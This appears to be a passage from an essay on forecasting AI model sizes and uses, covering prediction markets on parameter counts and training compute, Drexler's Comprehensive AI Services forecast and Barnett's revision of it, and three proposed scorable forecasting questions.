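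| 8x sparsity | 9.4 trillion | 75 trillion |
| 8x sparsity, half the compute and 450 trillion unique tokens | 3.7 trillion | 30 trillion |

Total parameters vary about thirteenfold across the table but active parameters vary less than fourfold, so forecasts of active parameters, and therefore of running costs, are safer than forecasts of total size. Hardware delays could also rule out five of the seven sizes, because four of Nvidia's current-style racks could serve at most about 110 trillion parameters.

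### Prediction markets on size

Forecasting sites collect many opinions, but their forecasts depend heavily on how a question is worded. Metaculus judged that the threshold set in Barnett (2020), *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, was met in March 2022. Yet traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, later put the chance of such a model existing by the end of 2025 at 6%. In the comments on Manifold's *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave the public record as 10 trillion.

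The two sites seem to have counted different things as a model. One Manifold trader asked whether 1,400 copies of Llama 2 merged into a mixture of experts would count, and was told yes, if the total reached 100 trillion parameters. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the total would be 98 trillion. Neither question set a standard for how useful the model had to be.

In 2023, Metaculus opened a stricter question with the same threshold and deadline, covering only models that use every parameter for every token. Forecasters at one point gave a 28% chance that such a model would reach the threshold by the deadline, and no developer has disclosed one that does. The same page shows a median forecast of 1,440 trillion parameters for the largest machine-learning model trained before 2030. That is very close to Nesov's figure for 2031, but it doesn't independently support his projection, because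 an experimental model that nobody uses might count.

Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) covered only open-weight models, whose sizes can be checked, and excluded useless ones by requiring that a model be "pretty good". Its prices, from only three traders, implied a median forecast of about 2.75 trillion parameters. The largest qualifying model at the deadline appears to have been DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3 came out in July with 2.8 trillion, so a model of almost exactly the forecast size arrived slightly after the deadline.

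A forecast can stay unresolved long after the event if developers keep the relevant figures secret. Manifold's market *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* was still open in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's release, with the probability at 93%. Another Manifold question, on whether post-training would use more compute than pretraining, allowed for cancelling the bets if the answer stayed unclear. Traders had little evidence beyond a suggestive figure for xAI's Grok 4.

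Training compute is easier to estimate than the size of a closed model. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, predicted a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave this a 28% chance. The prediction probably failed, since even Astra's estimate is lower. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked whether anyone would train a model with that much compute before June 2027. By December 2025 its *Forecasted Questions* page showed an 81% chance for a US organisation and 55% for one from elsewhere.

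The 81% looks reasonable now that Astra is so close, but the 55% looks much too high. To reach 10²⁷ operations by pretraining a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, Moonshot would need about 1,600 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A non-US developer would therefore need a far larger model or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning to get there within six months.

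### Drexler's forecast of many AI services

Precise forecasts of how foundation models will be used seem to be much rarer. The nearest question on Manifold is whether the market for foundation models will be more fragmented at the end of 2026 than in 2024, which traders gave a 71% chance. But fragmentation describes the number and shares of suppliers, and a market with fifty suppliers could still consist entirely of general-purpose models. The most detailed long-range forecast of use was made before ChatGPT was released.

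In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected general intelligence to come from a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. He called this forecast "Comprehensive AI Services". At the time, separate networks recognised faces and translated text. Drexler wrote that "generality is a challenge, not a default", and he expected diminishing returns from trying to make a single system cover all human knowledge.

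Drexler also described how such a collection could work as one system. Software would turn each task into a list of numbers and look for the service with the most similar list. If no service was close enough, a development service would build one. The user would have a single point of contact and might never know which services did the work.

OpenAI described GPT-2 a month after the report came out, and language models soon made Drexler's picture of separate systems look dated. The same general model can now translate a letter, write software and answer medical questions. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems but that a single technology provided many services instead. He still thought his basic picture held, because developers were adapting general models to particular roles through prompts and fine-tuning.

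The forecast did better on how products work. AlphaFold and GraphCast are separate systems that each do one job well, and routers in products such as ChatGPT choose a model for each request, much as Drexler imagined. But most of these products depend on a general model to understand the request, and Drexler did not foresee how much one model could do by itself.

Drexler also argued that self-modifying general agents would add little of value to a good set of services. The success of personal agents such as Meta's Muse shows that people want one system to handle varied tasks, but it doesn't settle his argument, because these products could consist of several services. His report was also partly a recommendation for how to build AI safely, and market success can't prove that right or wrong.

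### The revision after foundation models

In "Updating Drexler's CAIS model" (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's original forecast about AI services (CAIS) had missed the economics of foundation models. If it cost $1 trillion to train a separate system for each task, ten tasks would cost $10 trillion. If a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation cost $1 billion, the same ten tasks would cost $1.009 trillion, so developers would share one general model across many tasks.

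Barnett still expected specialisation because general models cost more to run. Companies would fine-tune a general model for their task, then compress it as much as they could while keeping its performance acceptable. A translation model could shrink a lot, but a model doing a chief executive's job might need to stay very general.

Much of this has happened. Airbnb fine-tuned a small Gemma model for its pricing checks, and Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. Barnett also expected most specialised models to be derived from a few shared base models, and Alibaba's Qwen models now have many thousands of derivatives.

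The revision seems to have overestimated how often companies would take the last step. Many just prompt a general model without changing its parameters. No survey shows what share of companies do this, so we can't say whether Barnett described the usual case or a common exception.

Barnett's forecast about suppliers has done worse. He expected a developer with a hundredth of the leader's training compute to have almost no market share. DeepSeek used about a hundredth of Astra's estimated compute to pretrain V4-Pro, and its smaller V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in October 2026. That ranking is based on tokens, so Barnett's forecast could still be more accurate for revenue.

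### What the forecasters disagree about

Some of these disagreements are about facts that a developer could reveal. Estimates of GPT-5.5's size have ranged from 1.5 trillion to 9.7 trillion parameters, and outsiders look for indirect clues. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a 2-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE" as an example in a 2026 presentation, one observer took it as strong evidence about OpenAI's models. The amount of unique training data is another such fact, and a correct figure would noticeably change Nesov's projection.

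Better data wouldn't resolve disagreements about definitions, such as whether the size of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash includes its lookup memory. Two forecasters who agree that a bank will run its fraud checks on Claude might also disagree about whether that counts as general-purpose or task-specific use.

Future inventions are harder to account for. Nesov says his projection applies only while the current approach to AI remains relevant, and warns that algorithmic advances can come suddenly. Drexler and Altman both made their forecasts shortly before such an advance. GPT-2 appeared a month after Drexler's report, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model the year after Altman's remark. If developers found a good way for models to keep learning after release, a general model could become specialised just by working at one company. That would make fine-tuning less important and the distinction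 between general and specialised models much less useful.

### Three questions that forecasters could score

1. **Largest open-weight model.** Before 1 January 2029, will a developer release an open-weight language model with at least 10 trillion total parameters that scores higher than Kimi K3 on the same version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index? The developer's documentation decides the count, which includes any lookup memory. Merged copies of separately trained models do not qualify.

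2. **Typical model.** In October 2028, will at least half the tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten most-used models go through models with 20 billion or fewer active parameters? If a developer publishes several figures, the highest one counts. A model of undisclosed size counts as larger than 20 billion.

3. **Specialised use.** During 2028, will the median company in a random sample of at least 200 US companies that use language models send at least a quarter of its requests to specialised ones? A model counts as specialised if someone trained or fine-tuned its parameters for one task or domain. A prompt alone doesn't count, and the companies must answer from their usage records.

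The 10-trillion-parameter threshold is demanding but realistic. If the largest open-weight model keeps growing at 57% a year, the average rate between GPT-3 and Kimi K3, it will have about 8.5 trillion parameters at the deadline. On OpenRouter, the share going to small active models was at least 38% in October 2026, counting only V4.1 Flash. Specialised use has no comparable starting figure, so someone would have to run the survey now and again in 2028 to see which way companies are moving.
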